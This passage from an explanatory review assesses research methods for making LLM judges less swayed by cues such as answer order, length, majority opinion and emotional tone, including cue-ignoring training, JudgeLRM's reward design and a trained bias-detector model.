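| Order of two answers | 51 | 48 | 49 |
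| Average of all eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The trained cue lost nearly all its effect, which is close to displacement. The untrained cues lost 37% of theirs on average, although the control training accounts for 5 of the 16 points of that drop. Training on a single wording of the suggestion, instead of many paraphrases, reduced the effect of untrained cues by only 20%.

The untrained cue that matters most for judges is the order of two answers, because this was the only test in which the model judged other models' output. Training made no real difference to how much the order affected its judgments. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to learn to ignore. Their method also can't train on position directly, because it needs a version of the prompt without the cue, and two answers always come in some order.

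When Chua and colleagues trained the model only on direct answers, the average effect of the untrained cues on its reasoned answers fell from 43 to 30 points. The full method, which trains the chain of thought, reduced it to 27. Much of the benefit therefore came from weakening the cue's influence on the answer, which did not require showing the model how to reason when a cue is present.

The method teaches a model to ignore cues rather than evaluate them. This is right in training, where the suggestions point to random options and so carry no information. Outside training, the person making the suggestion may know the answer. Chua and colleagues didn't test whether the model still benefited from a correct suggestion, but they found that its accuracy fell from 52% to 45% on tasks that required it to repeat a user's mistake, where ignoring the user gives the wrong answer. On ordinary questions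 without a cue, its accuracy was 61.5%, about the same as the control's 61.1%.

### Rewarding accurate verdicts

Reinforcement learning can train a judge to reason toward accurate judgments with a reward that has no term for any cue. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained two small Qwen2.5 models to reason about a pair of answers and then score each from 1 to 10. The prompt told the models to avoid bias from order, length and style. A model earned 2 points for ranking the two answers the same way as the reference scores and lost 1.5 points otherwise. It could earn smaller rewards for matching the scores closely, separating the answers clearly and using the right format.

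Position was the only cue they tested. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model gave the same verdict in both orders 84.5% of the time, up from 77.1%. It favoured whichever answer came first in 5.4% of pairs, down from 13.0%, and whichever came second in about 10%, as before. When order still changed its verdict, the trained model therefore favoured the second answer almost two to one, whereas the original model had slightly favoured the first.

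The training may have reduced the cue's weight or only diluted the cue. Chen and colleagues don't break down their results by the quality gap between the answers, which would help distinguish these possibilities. The reference scores used in training also came from GPT-4, so if GPT-4 scores padded answers higher, the reward trains the model to do the same.

They also tested length directly by adding a small bonus for chains of thought longer than 120 tokens. On a benchmark with human labels, this lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall across wins, losses and ties, from 75.1 to 71.3. The share of verdicts that agreed with the human labels stayed at 78.3%, so the bonus may not have made the judge worse overall, but it clearly didn't make it better. This supports the view that length alone contributes little, though 120 tokens is a low threshold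 for a model trained to reason.

### A second model that looks for bias

*Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao et al., 2025) trains a second model to check the judge's verdicts, rather than training the judge itself. This model, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector, reads the question, the answers and the verdict, then writes an analysis that ends with "yes" if the verdict is biased or "no" if it isn't. If the answer is "yes", the judge reconsiders its verdict using the analysis. The cycle repeats until the detector answers "no" or the process reaches a limit.

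To make training data for bias detectors, Yang and colleagues gave judges the same items with and without one of four cues (length, position, majority opinion or emotional tone). They labelled a verdict biased if the judge was right without the cue and wrong with it. A larger reasoning model then explained each case, and they kept only the explanations that reached the correct label. They trained detectors with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on about 1,670 such explanations.

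The 8-billion-parameter detector raised the average accuracy of eight judges by 37 points on the length items, 10 on the majority items and 9 on the tone items. Their consistency when the order was swapped rose by 7 points. Telling Llama-3.1-70B to avoid particular biases raised its accuracy on the length items only from 56% to 58%, while the detector raised it to 94%.

The large gain on length needs a different interpretation. These items are school maths problems in which Yang and colleagues cut the correct solution down to its final answer, about 2 tokens, and left the wrong solution at about 139. This removes the correct solution's working as well as shortening it. The detector comes from a reasoning model that can probably solve many of these problems, so its analysis may simply give the judge the right answer.

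A further test with GPT-4o fits this explanation. When GPT-4o received only the detector's "yes" or "no" on whether it was biased, its accuracy on the length items rose from 72% to 76%. With the detector's full analysis, which compared the two answers, it rose to 91%. A useful control would have the same small model state which answer it prefers, without mentioning bias.

Yang and colleagues ran something close to a test for selective correction. They built one set of items in which the longer answer is always right and another in which the majority is always right, then compared their detector with one trained on the labels without the explanations. The label-only detector did well on the original test but misclassified most of the new items, including every length item. In the original length and majority items, the cue always favoured the worse answer, so the label-only detector could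 succeed by flagging any verdict for the longer or more popular answer. The detector trained on explanations still performed well on both new sets.

This is better evidence of selective correction than the other remedies provide. A detector that rarely flagged anything would also score well on the new sets, where "no" is always the right label, but the trained detectors with at least 7 billion parameters caught 70% to 79% of the biased verdicts in the main test. The main gap is that Yang and colleagues scored the detector's labels on the new sets and not the judge's final verdicts, which users would rely on.

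A reasoning model without this training flagged more verdicts as biased, whether or not they were. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* also tested DeepSeek-R1, which was told to look for bias but not fine-tuned to detect it. It caught 91% of the biased verdicts, more than any trained detector. Its precision was 70% on a test set with equal numbers of biased and unbiased verdicts, which implies that it also flagged about 39% of the unbiased ones, compared with 14% for the much smaller trained detector, which has 8 billion parameters.

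The gains were smaller on new questions. On items from LLMBar and another benchmark, JudgeBench, the 8-billion-parameter detector raised average accuracy against length and majority cues by only 1 to 2 points, and the 14-billion-parameter version raised it by 5 to 11. The cues in these tests were still ones used in training. Yang and colleagues did not test the detector on an untrained cue such as an expert's endorsement, where misleading evidence is hardest to separate from sound evidence.
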